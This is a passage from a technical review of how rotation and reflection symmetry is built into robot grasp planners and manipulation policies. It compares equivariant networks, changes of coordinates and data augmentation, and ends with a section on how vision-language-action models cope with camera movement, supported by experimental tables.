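As with the arrowhead detector, the scores move along the list, but each step is now 22.5 degrees. After a quarter turn, the best angle should change from 135 degrees to 135 + 90 = 225 degrees, which is the same grasp as 45 degrees.

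The robot learns by trying a grasp and recording 1 for success or 0 for failure. The angle network trains directly on that result. But a failed grasp at 40 degrees doesn't mean that the position was bad, so after a failure, the position network's training target is the highest score that the angle network gives to any of the other seven angles at that point.

Zhu and colleagues also use augmentation. The position network has exact symmetry only for quarter turns, but the gripper can choose among much finer angles. So the program stores eight extra copies of every grasp. In each copy, it turns and shifts the image and the grasp together and keeps the result unchanged.

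### Learning from 600 grasps

In the main experiment, a robot arm moved 15 objects back and forth between two trays. It started with an untrained network and had no simulated practice. It released each object at a random position in the other tray and counted a grasp as successful if something stopped the fingers from closing. It made 600 attempts in about an hour and a half. Two earlier projects cited in the paper had used 50,000 grasps over 700 hours and 580,000 grasps over 800 robot hours, although those robots weren't learning exactly the same task.

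Zhu and colleagues trained two older designs under the same conditions. FC-GQ-CNN outputs one map of scores for each gripper angle. VPG has a single output map and rotates the input image once for each angle it scores, which is a form of canonicalization. Both were trained with augmentation, taking eight training steps on randomly rotated and shifted copies after each grasp. The table gives the percentage of successful grasps on objects outside the training set, with each figure based on 400 grasps.

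| | Easy objects | Hard objects | Training time per grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPG with augmentation | 61.8 | 52.5 | 12.1 s |
| FC-GQ-CNN with augmentation | 82.8 | 74.3 | 1.55 s |
| Equivariant networks | 95.0 | 87.0 | 1.11 s |

In simulation, the equivariant networks did at least as well after 150 attempts as any of the older designs after 1,500. Augmentation helped the older designs, but each further increase helped less.

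These comparisons probably overstate the effect of symmetry, since the new method also used a different training target and chose which grasps to try differently. A better test replaced only the equivariant layers with ordinary ones, keeping about the same number of weights. This version did worst of all the variants. Another variant, a single ordinary network with augmentation, did somewhat better but still much worse than the full method.

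The equivariant networks also did best on Jacquard, a large set of images with labelled grasps, when trained on random samples of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 images. Jacquard's usual test accepts any angle within 30 degrees of a labelled one. This is lenient, because always guessing the same angle would pass that part of the test a third of the time for an object with a single correct angle.

Symmetry made learning faster but didn't raise success rates above the usual limit. The method levelled off at 93.9% after 1,500 simulated attempts. Zhu and colleagues were disappointed that, like other grasp detectors, it stayed in the low to middle 90s. *Grasp Learning* (2022), a review by Robert Platt, who also worked on the method, reports 93.5% in clutter for an earlier convolutional network on a different robot.

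The causes of failure suggest why. Badly chosen grasps caused 65% of failures on the easy objects (about 3 in every 100 attempts) and 33% on the hard objects (about 4 in every 100). The other failures came from crowded trays, distorted depth readings and sensible grasps that slipped. Symmetry does little to prevent the last two.

### Transparent objects and longer training

Depth cameras often miss glass and clear plastic. In the 2023 extension, *On Robot Grasp Learning Using Equivariant Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues switched to colour images and again trained for 600 grasps. The robot succeeded on 85.3% of attempts with the transparent objects it had trained on and 83.3% with new ones. With depth images, the success rate during training was more than 40% lower.

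Replacing the black trays with white ones lowered it by more than 30%, because transparent objects stand out less against white. A rotation-equivariant network is guaranteed to treat a rotated scene consistently, but this doesn't help when the objects are barely visible in the image.

The extension also added reflections to the angle network, which sped up learning during roughly the first 300 grasps. To discourage collisions, it reduced the reward for a successful grasp from 1 to 0.8 if the grasp bumped into something.

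In a further simulation, the researchers trained the equivariant networks and the two best older methods for 20,000 grasps. The equivariant networks still performed better at the end, so their advantage wasn't limited to early training. In another simulation, they removed the smaller parts of the method one at a time. Removing the special training target reduced performance the most, while removing augmentation reduced it only slightly because the main symmetries were already built into the layers.

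### Equivariant policies since 2024

Zhu and colleagues' robot chooses a grasp and carries it out without checking the camera again. Much of the later work uses diffusion policies, which start with a random sequence of gripper movements and refine it in small steps until it suits the current camera images. The robot carries out part of the sequence, takes new images and repeats the process. *Equivariant Diffusion Policy* (Wang, Hart and colleagues, 2024) builds rotation symmetry about the vertical axis into such a policy. Across 12 simulated tasks, the resulting policy's average success rate was 21.9 percentage points higher than an ordinary diffusion policy's.

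Improving the movements in many small steps is slow, and *EfficientFlow* (2025) reports higher success rates than that policy with far fewer steps. Song, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Volumetric Grasping*, found that building in equivariance to quarter turns about the vertical axis also improved grasp planners that work from three-dimensional scans.

Building symmetry into every layer is complicated, and a change of coordinates can do part of the job. In *A Practical Guide for Incorporating Symmetry in Diffusion Policy* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the camera sits on the gripper, and the network outputs movements measured from the gripper's current pose. Let *T* be that pose and *A* the network's output, so that the gripper should move to *TA*. If the whole scene and the gripper move together by *g*, the camera sees the same picture and the network outputs the same *A*. The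 new target is

(gT)A = g(TA),

which is the old target moved by *g*. An invariant network therefore produces an equivariant policy. This is canonicalization, with the gripper as the reference. The invariant network in the rod example failed because its fixed angle was relative to the table.

The guarantee holds only if the network does not use *T* itself. Wang, Hu and colleagues let the network use it because the pose is useful, so their policies are only approximately equivariant. The table gives average success rates in percent over 12 simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task.

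| Movements measured from | Image network | Success |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed point in the room | Ordinary | 40.8 |
| The gripper | Ordinary | 46.7 |
| The gripper | Equivariant to eight rotations | 55.8 |
| The gripper | Pretrained on photographs | 57.3 |
| The gripper | Pretrained, averaged over eight rotations | 61.4 |
| *Equivariant Diffusion Policy*, camera images | | 53.7 |
| *Equivariant Diffusion Policy*, 3D grid from four depth cameras | | 63.9 |

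Changing the coordinates gained 5.9 points, and equivariant layers in the image network gained another 9.1. The change of coordinates makes the policy nearly equivariant, but only to movements of the gripper and the scene together. The equivariant layers can also handle an object that lies at a new angle to the gripper and so appears rotated in the image.

Symmetry wasn't enough for good results, however. A third way of writing the movements, with each step measured from the one before, has the same invariance but scored only 37.9%. The researchers suspect that these step-by-step changes give the network less information about the whole path.

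### Equivariance against augmentation

In 2022, equivariant layers beat the best augmented design by about 12 points on both sets of real objects. *EquiBot* (2024), another diffusion policy, presents its built-in symmetry as a replacement for augmentation. More recent results favor equivariance less clearly.

Augmentation for a grasping robot has to rotate the action along with the picture, which is difficult when the picture is flat and the action is three-dimensional. *Pix2Act* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) solves this by predicting the paths of four points on the gripper as they would appear in each of two gripper-mounted cameras. During training, the program can then rotate each picture and its paths together, by an angle chosen separately for each camera. To control the robot, it combines the two sets of paths into one three-dimensional movement.

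On ten simulated tasks, Pix2Act averaged 75.2% success, compared with 63.1% and 53.6% for the two versions of *Equivariant Diffusion Policy*. When Huang and colleagues removed this augmentation, the average on four tasks fell from 69.3% to 51.0%. Augmentation can therefore help a lot, but these results don't show that it works better than equivariant layers, because the policies also used different cameras and represented actions differently. When the same network predicted movements in space instead of paths in the images, its success rate fell by at least 13.8 points.

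*What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner* (Sevincel, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, though on a different task. The planner had to find a path for a small sphere through 40 obstacles. With ordinary room coordinates, 14.60% of its paths were free of collisions, slightly fewer than the 15.6% for a straight line from start to goal. Measuring everything from the midpoint between start and goal, with one axis along the line joining them, raised the collision-free share to 51.10%.

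This change of coordinates leaves one rotation undetermined, the roll about that line. Sevincel tried augmentation, averaging over rotations and equivariant layers for this roll, and each added less than one point. The planner had already learned to treat different rolls almost alike, so there was little left to correct. With equivariant layers, the planner did reach any given success rate two to three times sooner, which fits the fast learning Zhu and colleagues saw.

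Sevincel also found that a planner's measured equivariance doesn't predict how well it works. Two planners with about the same small deviation from exact symmetry differed by 28 points in success. Giving the planner the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle, which does not enforce symmetry, helped more than the change of coordinates (40.0 points against 36.5).

In these experiments, the choice of coordinates often matters as much as how symmetry is enforced. Equivariant layers have their clearest advantage when data are scarce and no convenient coordinates remove the rotation in advance, as with an overhead camera and a few hundred grasps. None of these methods helps with transformations outside the chosen group. In *Symmetries Here and There, Combined Everywhere* (2026), a rotation-equivariant policy that learned to trace letters could also trace rotated ones but failed when the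 letters changed size.

### Deliberately chosen orientations

Zhu and colleagues dropped their objects into the tray at random, so 95.0% is an average over random arrangements. Searching for difficult arrangements might reveal many more failures, as searching over rotations of photographs did, but nobody appears to have tried this with an overhead grasp planner.

Recent attacks on grasping change things other than orientation. *Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) designs image patches that influence where a robot grasps, to protect people's hands. *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to cameras that also record depth. *AdvGrasp* (2025) alters the shape of the object. *SE(3)-Equivariant Diffusion Policy in Spherical Fourier Space* (2025) includes one of the few tests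 that deliberately vary orientation. It tilts the table by up to 30 degrees, but chooses the tilt at random.

Both of Zhu and colleagues' networks are equivariant to quarter turns, so turning the whole tray by 90 degrees should turn the scores and the preferred grasp with it. An attacker would therefore only need to search a 90-degree range of rotations. Within that range, the position network is not guaranteed to be exactly equivariant, and a small turn could make it prefer a different object.

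The assumption r(s, a) = r(gs, ga) covers rotations of the whole scene, but not turning one object while its neighbours stay still. If the object lies alone, the patch around it rotates, and the angle network can rotate the grasp to match. In a crowded tray, the same turn may push the object against another one and leave no room for the fingers. An attacker would probably do more damage by arranging the objects badly than by turning the tray.

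A test of this kind would also have to allow for chance, because a good grasp can slip, whereas a classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same image. Suppose a planner has a 95% chance of success at each of eight orientations. If the tester tries each orientation once and counts the scene only when all eight grasps succeed, the scene has a 0.95⁸, or about 66%, chance of counting, even though no orientation is worse than another. The tester would have to repeat the grasp many times at each orientation, find the one with the lowest success rate, and retest it to check that the low rate wasn't due to chance.

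## Grasping in three dimensions, where gravity and the arm break the symmetry

A gripper that always comes straight down needs only a position and one angle. A gripper that can also reach in from the side needs three numbers for its position and three for its orientation, and the matching symmetry group is SE(3). As with the overhead gripper, a model that scores a given grasp should be invariant when the object and the gripper move together, while a model that proposes a grasp from the object alone should be equivariant.

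### Scoring a given grasp

The simplest invariant scorer uses the gripper as its reference, like the policies with a camera on the gripper. It measures every point on the object relative to the gripper's position and orientation, then passes these coordinates to an ordinary network. PointNetGPD (2019) works this way. It is slow because each candidate grasp gives new coordinates, so the network has to process the whole point cloud again. The scorer in GraspGen, a newer planner, is fast because it processes the cloud once and adds the grasp at the end. But by then the network has merged all the points into one summary and may have lost the details near the fingers.

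Seo, Won and colleagues (2026), in *EquiGQNet*, get most of both advantages from equivariant features. Their network describes each point with arrows instead of plain numbers. A layer adds arrows together using learned weights, then scales each one by a factor computed from dot products between arrows. Rotation doesn't affect the weights or the dot products, so turning the cloud *x* turns its features: e(gx) = g e(x). To score a grasp with orientation *R*, the network needs the features of the cloud as seen from the gripper, and equivariance gives

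e(R⁻¹x) = R⁻¹e(x).

The program can therefore process the cloud once and merely rotate the stored arrows for each candidate. If the object and the gripper both turn by *g*, the features become g e(x), the gripper's orientation becomes *gR*, and

(gR)⁻¹ g e(x) = R⁻¹g⁻¹g e(x) = R⁻¹e(x).

The rotated features are invariant, so ordinary layers can compute the score from them. The program also adds the gripper's position to the features of every point before it merges the points.

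In simulation, the planner started with 256 candidate grasps per object and refined them over ten rounds of 128. The table compares three scorers in this search by the percentage of successful grasps in clutter and the planning time for five objects.

| | Retail items | Complex shapes | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquiGQNet | 99.8 | 86.0 | 0.48 s |
| PointNetGPD | 97.9 | 91.0 | 3.31 s |
| GraspGen scorer | 94.1 | 71.1 | 0.25 s |

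The five-point gap between EquiGQNet and PointNetGPD on complex shapes is more than twice its standard error, though Seo and colleagues call the two comparable. On a real robot with household objects, the two had almost the same success rate (95.2% and 94.8%), but EquiGQNet made 230 picks per hour and PointNetGPD made 153.

Symmetry mainly made the scorer faster. A version with ordinary layers, which reprocessed the cloud for every grasp, succeeded in 85.6% of attempts on complex shapes, about the same as EquiGQNet, but took 7.2 seconds to plan. Another ordinary network processed the cloud only once and received the orientation as extra numbers. It planned about as fast as EquiGQNet but succeeded in only 72.5% of attempts.

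Equivariant features did not help when the network merged all the points before it received the grasp. Success was then 24.4% with equivariant layers and 60.1% with ordinary ones.

The Edge Grasp Network (2023), which its developers describe as SE(3)-invariant, scores only grasps tied to points sampled from the visible surface, so it can miss a good grasp between those points. In the same simulated clutter, a pretrained copy succeeded in 55.6% of attempts on complex shapes, but unlike the other scorers, it hadn't been trained on Seo and colleagues' data.

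### Proposing a grasp

OrbitGrasp (2024) builds SE(3) equivariance into a transformer that predicts grasps at patches of the surface. The exact symmetry takes a lot of memory and computation. Song and colleagues report that OrbitGrasp needs more than 40 gigabytes of graphics memory and produces 17 grasps per second, while VGN, an ordinary convolutional planner, can predict more than 100,000 per second.

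*EQUIDEXFLOW* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) proposes grasps for a hand with four fingers and 16 joints. Its model predicts several quantities at once, and they should not all change in the same way when the object moves.

| Output | When the object turns and shifts |
|---|---|
| Wrist pose | Turns and shifts |
| Contact point of each fingertip | Turns and shifts |
| Surface direction and force at each contact | Turn |
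| Joint angles of the fingers | Stay the same |

The model starts from a random wrist pose and moves it towards a grasp in ten steps, using an equivariant network to choose the direction of each step. Because the start is random, the model gives a distribution of grasps that turns with the object. This avoids the difficulty with a cylinder, where an even spread of angles can be equivariant but no single angle can.

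A fingertip slips if the sideways force on it exceeds the pressing force times the friction coefficient μ. The last step of the force prediction therefore shortens the sideways force f_t until

‖f_t‖ ≤ μ f_n,

where f_n is the pressing force. Rotation preserves lengths, so this step keeps the equivariance. With it, none of the predicted forces broke the friction limit, and without it all of them did. The guarantee depends on the model's own estimate of the surface direction, however, and a force can still slip if that estimate is wrong.

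Across 200 random rotations, the wrist pose departed from exact equivariance by less than 0.04 degrees and the joint angles didn't change. But the predicted contact points were off by about 4 centimetres on average, and the force directions by 54 to 65 degrees, which Enwerem and colleagues attribute to crude surface directions in the training data. A separate optimisation then moves the hand until its fingertips reach the predicted contacts. The test grasps came from the same 81 objects as the training grasps, so these figures don't measure performance on new shapes.

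### Gravity picks out the vertical

Suppose a robot holds a hammer by the end of its handle. If the hammer hangs straight down, the grip may be secure. If the hammer is held level, its heavy head twists the handle in the robot's fingers, so the grasp is less likely to succeed even though the contact between hand and handle is the same.

The chance of success r(s, a) therefore has a third input, the direction of gravity *d*. The full symmetry is

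r(gs, ga, gd) = r(s, a, d),

but turning a real object doesn't turn gravity. Only the transformations with gd = d remain, which are shifts and rotations about the vertical axis. A planner that sees nothing but the object's shape and is exactly equivariant to every rotation would keep the same grip on the hammer however it lay.

The predicted forces have the same problem. If four fingertip forces support an object's weight and then tip 90 degrees with the object, they push sideways while the weight still pulls down. Enwerem and colleagues therefore express gravity in the object's own frame and include it both when they train the model to balance forces and when they rank its grasps. Training with terms for balance, friction and collisions left an average residual imbalance of 0.46, compared with 1.58 without them. Their robot trials turned the objects only about the vertical axis, where gravity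 causes no conflict.

The table breaks the symmetry too, because a gripper can't come up through it. Seo and colleagues handle this outside the network. Their scorer accepts a grasp from any direction, but the planner rejects any approach tilted by more than 45 degrees. This rule suits a tabletop, but a robot taking objects from a shelf would need the side approaches it excludes.

### Keeping only quarter turns

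Song and colleagues build in only quarter turns about the vertical. Objects on a table usually stand or lie in a few stable positions but can face any way, so rotation about this axis accounts for most of the variation. Their network has to learn the rest from data.

The restriction also allows a more efficient design. The program projects the features of a three-dimensional grid onto three planes, giving a top view and two side views. A quarter turn of the scene rotates the top view by 90 degrees, swaps the two side views, and mirrors one of them. A network equivariant to quarter turns can therefore process the top view, while a second network, equivariant to reflection, processes both side views. This wouldn't work at 45 degrees, because the new side views would show the scene from directions that neither old view had covered.

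Compared with an equivariant network that processes the whole grid, this design cut training memory from 17.2 to 3.9 gigabytes and computation by a factor of more than 20. Its success rate in simulation was 93.7%, against 89.9% for the larger network. Keeping the same architecture but replacing the equivariant layers with ordinary ones lowered the rate from 93.7% to 90.9%, so symmetry accounted for about three points.

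Song and colleagues used the design in two planners. EquiGIGA, developed from the ordinary planner GIGA, outputs one orientation at each position, and EquiIGD generates orientations from random starting values. The next table gives the percentage of successful grasps in simulation for objects either standing close together or dropped in a pile.

| | Standing, mild noise | Piled, mild noise | Standing, heavy noise | Piled, heavy noise | Time per scene |
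|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIGA | 89.9 | 76.3 | 84.8 | 69.5 | 0.024 s |
| Edge Grasp Network | 92.5 | 91.5 | 54.1 | 50.5 | 0.7–0.8 s |
| OrbitGrasp | 98.1 | 91.6 | 71.1 | 69.3 | 3.2 s |
| Overhead planner | 98.6 | 87.3 | 86.0 | 72.4 | 0.011 s |
| EquiGIGA | 95.4 | 91.3 | 94.5 | 79.1 | 0.025 s |
| EquiIGD | 96.0 | 91.4 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 0.052 s |

With mild noise in the depth images, OrbitGrasp's larger symmetry group gave it at most a two-point advantage over EquiIGD, and it took about 60 times as long. The overhead planner, a 2023 method by Zhu and colleagues, was the fastest of the six and, with mild noise, had the best success rate on standing objects. However, it always used a view from directly above, while the others in that test used a random viewpoint for each scene.

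With heavy noise, the performance of the Edge Grasp Network and OrbitGrasp fell far more than that of the new planners. Song and colleagues blame unreliable estimates of the surface direction, on which both methods depend. The comparison is not quite fair, because they used pretrained copies of those two networks and the camera position changed along with the noise. But with their real camera, which was also noisy, the Edge Grasp Network succeeded in 73.4% of attempts on standing objects and EquiGIGA in 88.5%.

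Augmentation did not replace the built-in symmetry. Song and colleagues trained an ordinary version of EquiGIGA on scenes in all four orientations, then measured how consistently its outputs responded to rotation. The scores, which should stay the same, were most consistent at the quarter turns used in training. The gripper orientations, which should turn with the scene, were no more consistent at those angles than at others. The network had therefore learned some of the invariance but much less of the equivariance. Augmentation also generally lowered the success rate of the version of EquiIGD with ordinary layers, perhaps because a network of fixed size had to learn every grasp in four orientations.

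The built-in symmetry also had drawbacks. EquiGIGA was worse than the ordinary versions at predicting which parts of the scene are solid, including the parts hidden from the camera. Its symmetry is also not guaranteed for rotations between quarter turns or for an object that tips over.

### Leaving the arm's reach to a later stage

An arm bolted to a table can reach some positions easily and others not at all. If an object turns by 120 degrees, an equivariant planner turns the grasp by the same angle, which may put the wrist behind the object, out of the arm's reach.

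EquiDexFlow handles this problem after generating the grasps. It draws ten candidates and ranks them by how well they balance the object's weight and avoid collisions, among other things. The robot then takes the highest-ranked grasp for which the arm can complete the whole movement without hitting the table. This last choice is deliberately not equivariant, since the arm's base and the table stay where they are. Because the choice comes after generation, the same generator can also work with a new table or obstacle without retraining.

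The measured adjustments were small. The program moved the fingertips by at most 0.39 millimetres to keep the finger joints away from their limits, and a similar adjustment for the arm moved the palm by up to 6 millimetres. The benefit of the reach test is harder to judge, because in a check on four objects the arm could already reach the top-ranked grasp at both 0 and 120 degrees, so the test had nothing to reject.

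The physical robot picked up and held all six test objects, including four that it grasped at both angles. It used a different hand from the one in training, so the program had to recompute the joint angles from the fingertip positions. These trials show that the method can work, but there were too few to give a useful success rate.

Results were less favourable in a simulated shaking test. Twelve of the 18 grasps passed, and for four of the nine objects, the grasp passed at one angle but failed at the other. Gravity was turned off, so it can't explain the difference. Either the two grasps were not exact rotated copies of each other, or the simulated contacts were sensitive to very small changes.

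### Learning where the symmetry fails

Obstacles and joint limits often break a symmetry in only a few places. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the symmetry everywhere else. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns from rewards by trial and error. It estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action *a* in state *s* by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. An error in one state's estimated value therefore spreads to all the states that lead to it.

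To measure the damage, they compare the real task with a symmetric version that averages its rewards and movements over the group. Let ε_R be the difference in reward for one state and action, and let ε_P be the difference between the probabilities of the next states. The error in a single update is at most

δ = ε_R + 2γV ε_P,

where γ is the discount factor and *V* is the largest possible value. After repeated updates, the values in the two versions can differ by as much as

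max δ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, the largest local error can grow by a factor of up to 100 and affect states where the symmetry holds perfectly.

The remedy is a switch λ(s, a), which is 0 where the robot should rely on the symmetry and 1 where it shouldn't. The limit then becomes max (1 − λ)δ / (1 − γ). It falls to zero if λ is 1 wherever the symmetry breaks, but because it depends on the largest remaining error, a single large error where λ is 0 keeps it high.

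To find where the symmetry breaks, Chang and colleagues train two networks, one equivariant and one unconstrained, to predict what happens after each action. Where the symmetry holds, both can learn the right prediction. Where an obstacle blocks a movement in one direction but not in the matching direction, the equivariant network can only predict a compromise, so the two predictions differ. Cases with unusually large differences become training examples for the switch, which chooses between an equivariant and an ordinary value network. A second switch does the same for the policy and turns off the symmetry if it appears to break for any available action.

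In a grid world without obstacles, the switching method learned as quickly as a strictly equivariant one. As the researchers added obstacles, up to 40, the strict method deteriorated fastest and the switching method stayed ahead of the rest. On a simulated UR5e arm that had to reach a given position and orientation, strictly and approximately equivariant methods became unstable or failed, while the switching method performed best. In a simpler reaching task, it did about as well as the strict method. For a simulated swimmer whose symmetry was nearly exact, the strict method did slightly better.

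None of these tasks involved grasping, and the extra networks lengthen training. The method also helps little with gravity, which affects nearly every state. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the switch mostly selects the ordinary network.

A simpler remedy in the grid world would be to include the obstacles in the robot's input. They break the symmetry because the robot receives only its own position and the goal. If it also received the obstacles, turning the robot, goal, obstacles and action together would keep the action correct. A switch is most useful when the cause of the asymmetry is missing from the input or hard to describe.

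### Two arms with different jobs

A robot with two matching arms has a mirror symmetry. If the scene is reflected, the left arm should do what the right arm did before, with its movements mirrored. Zhang, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *EquiBim*, encourage this with a penalty during training,

‖π(S(o)) − S(π(o))‖,

where *o* is the observation, π the policy and *S* the reflection, which also exchanges the arms. The penalty works with any network and adds no computation when the robot is running.

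On eight simulated tasks, it raised the average success rate in all four combinations of input and output. The largest gain was from 34.1% to 43.6%, for policies that use camera images and control the joints directly. Policies that use point clouds already did much better and gained three to four percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the symmetry helps more with images and joint angles because they carry less information about spatial layout.

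Performance got worse on several tasks, however, including one in which one arm hands a block to the other. The symmetry can still hold when the arms have different roles, because they can exchange roles if the block starts on the other side. It is incorrect if the task fixes the roles, for example by requiring the left arm always to give and the right arm always to receive. Wang, Zhu and colleagues' policy failed for this reason when it had to push two objects to fixed sides.

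A block in the middle causes another difficulty. If the scene is its own mirror image, then S(o) = o, and the penalty is zero only if π(o) = S(π(o)). The arms must then mirror each other, so both reach for the block or neither does. A policy that gives one answer per scene can't choose which arm goes first. The policy would have to choose at random or receive an extra signal that tells the arms apart.

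### Changing the object's shape

*AdvGrasp* (2025) attacks grasping by deforming the object so that it is harder for a gripper to lift and hold steady. Rotational equivariance doesn't protect against this, because it relates an object only to rotated copies of itself. If *x* is a mug and x′ is the deformed mug, no rotation turns one into the other, so f(gx) = g f(x) doesn't limit how much f(x′) can differ from f(x).

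Symmetry can even make such an attack more reliable. Since f(gx′) = g f(x′), a planner that chooses a bad grasp for the deformed mug at one angle chooses the same bad grasp, rotated to match, at every other angle in its group. Kamath and colleagues found the same for pixel attacks on invariant classifiers. A deformation may also leave the object with no secure grasp, and then a better planner wouldn't help.

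The Dex-Net adversarial objects, which were designed to be hard to grasp, give some idea of how planners handle awkward geometry. In Seo and colleagues' simulation, the ordinary network that reprocessed the point cloud from each gripper position did best on them, succeeding in 98.5% of attempts. EquiGQNet succeeded in 95.3% and the GraspGen scorer in 81.2%. A pretrained OrbitGrasp reached only 78.0% despite its SE(3) equivariance, and the equivariant network that merged the points too early reached 34.2%. Detailed information about the surface near the fingers therefore mattered much more than symmetry. These shapes are a milder test than a deliberate attack, because nobody designed them to defeat these particular planners.

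No published test seems to search for the object pose that a three-dimensional grasp planner handles worst. Seo and colleagues placed their objects at random, and the EquiDexFlow test used 200 rotations to check whether the outputs turned correctly, not whether the grasps held. For a planner that is equivariant to rotations about the vertical axis, a search would probably find more failures by tipping the object onto different sides than by spinning it on the table. Tipping changes how gravity loads the grasp and which surfaces the camera can see, and the planner's symmetry covers neither change.

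## Robot policies when the camera moves and when the object moves

Suppose a camera looks straight down at a screwdriver on a plain surface, with the robot arm out of view. Turning the camera 90 degrees clockwise makes the screwdriver appear to turn 90 degrees counter-clockwise. Keeping the camera still and turning the screwdriver 90 degrees counter-clockwise about the point directly below the camera produces exactly the same picture. The table gives positions in centimetres from that point, along the robot's own axes.

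| | Angle in the picture | Real position | Real angle | Right grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0° | (10, 0) | 0° | Original |
| Camera turned | 90° | (10, 0) | 0° | Unchanged |
| Screwdriver turned | 90° | (0, 10) | 90° | Turned by 90° |

A policy that ignores the turn in the picture succeeds if the camera turned, and a policy whose grasp turns with the picture succeeds if the screwdriver turned. In the other case, each misses the screwdriver by about 14 centimetres. If both events are equally likely, no policy that sees only the picture can succeed more than half the time, just as no classifier that is invariant to half turns can separate 6s from matching 9s. Choosing invariance or equivariance doesn't solve this, because the robot still can't tell whether the camera or the screwdriver turned.

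Let *C*, *B* and *O* be the poses of the camera, the robot's base and the object in the room. The picture depends on C⁻¹O, the object's pose as seen from the camera, while the right action depends on B⁻¹O, its pose as seen from the base. Moving the camera by *g* and moving the object by g⁻¹ give the same picture, since

(gC)⁻¹O = C⁻¹(g⁻¹O).

But the right action still depends on B⁻¹O if the camera moved, and on B⁻¹g⁻¹O if the object moved. To tell these apart, the robot has to know C⁻¹B, the base's pose as seen from the camera. Someone can measure it, or a program can work it out if the arm is in view, because the arm's joint sensors give the position of every link relative to the base. Then

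(C⁻¹B)⁻¹(C⁻¹O) = B⁻¹O,

which is what the action requires.

### How vision-language-action models cope

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to motor actions. Developers train it on a large collection of robot demonstrations, and users then fine-tune it on a few dozen demonstrations of their own tasks, usually filmed from one camera position. Since C⁻¹B never changes in that data, the model can memorise it along with the task.

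LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks, also films its demonstrations this way. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on these tasks after changing one thing at a time: the layout of the objects, the position of the main camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures or the image noise. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the models and three of the changes.

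| | Original | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 |

Six of the ten models succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks. When the camera moved, three of these fell below 20% and the other three fell to about 60%. A second camera on the robot's wrist made a large difference, as the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT show. Moving the main camera doesn't affect the wrist camera, which still shows where the object is relative to the gripper.

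The layout test both added objects to the table and moved the target object, so Fei and colleagues tested the two changes separately. For five models, including π0 and UniVLA, the extra objects hardly affected success, but moving the target reduced it sharply. They conclude that the models had partly memorised where each object usually lies. Such a policy keeps its action fixed when the action should move with the object.

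The models were also too insensitive to the instruction. On one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell almost to zero, and the models still tended to carry out the original task. This insensitivity would have looked like robustness in a test that only reworded instructions.

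Newer models do better. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) quotes results for π0.5, a successor to π0, of 96.9% on the original tasks, 86.0% with a changed layout and 72.0% with a moved camera.

Tsagkas and colleagues' own model, w²VLA, succeeded 88.6% of the time on the original tasks, 67.3% with changed layouts and 9.8% with a moved camera. In this test, the simulator gave w²VLA the outline of each target object, so errors in finding the object can't account for the drop. The model marks the target on a coarse map of the image and uses the mark's position to decide where to move. When the object moves, the mark moves with it and the arm usually follows. Tsagkas and colleagues explain that the mark's position in the image corresponds to a place on the table only for the training camera, so moving the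 camera shifts the mark and sends the arm to the wrong place. They suggest using depth and the camera's measured position to place the mark in three dimensions.

### Re-creating the training view

The most direct remedy for a moved camera is to give the policy the image the camera would have taken from its training position. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a network that generates new views of a scene. The network takes the current images and the poses of the current and training cameras, and renders the scene from the training position about 27 times a second. The policy then runs on these images without modification. This is canonicalization applied to the camera. The action does not have to be transformed back afterwards, because the correct action in the robot's own coordinates does not depend on where the camera is.

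In the opening example, AnyCamVLA would restore the original picture if the camera had turned and leave the new picture unchanged if the screwdriver had turned. It can distinguish the two cases only because somebody has measured the camera's pose.

The next table gives average success rates over all four groups of LIBERO tasks after small, medium and large random movements of the main camera. The largest movements went up to 15 centimetres and 60 degrees.

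| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.4 | 72.2 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 trained on extra camera positions | 87.6 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| π0.5 with AnyCamVLA | 96.4 | 94.8 | 92.5 |

Training on extra camera positions (augmentation) made π0.5 steadier but lowered its success rate by almost 5 points when the main camera moved slightly. AnyCamVLA avoided that loss. When the wrist camera moved instead, π0.5 succeeded in only 28.6% of the longest tasks, compared with 83.1% after augmentation and 88.6% with AnyCamVLA. So the wrist camera helps protect a policy against movements of the main camera, but the policy is vulnerable when the wrist camera itself moves. Heo and colleagues observed that a 3-centimetre shift of the wrist camera can halve the success rate.

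*WARP-VLA* (2026) adapts the wrist camera's image features instead of redrawing the whole picture. It reports an average success rate 6 points above AnyCamVLA's when the wrist camera has moved, so redrawing may not be necessary. Adding more cameras isn't enough by itself. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports that π0.5 lost 16 points when four cameras moved to unfamiliar positions, while a policy designed for changing camera arrangements lost less than one.

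### Training for the same action from every view

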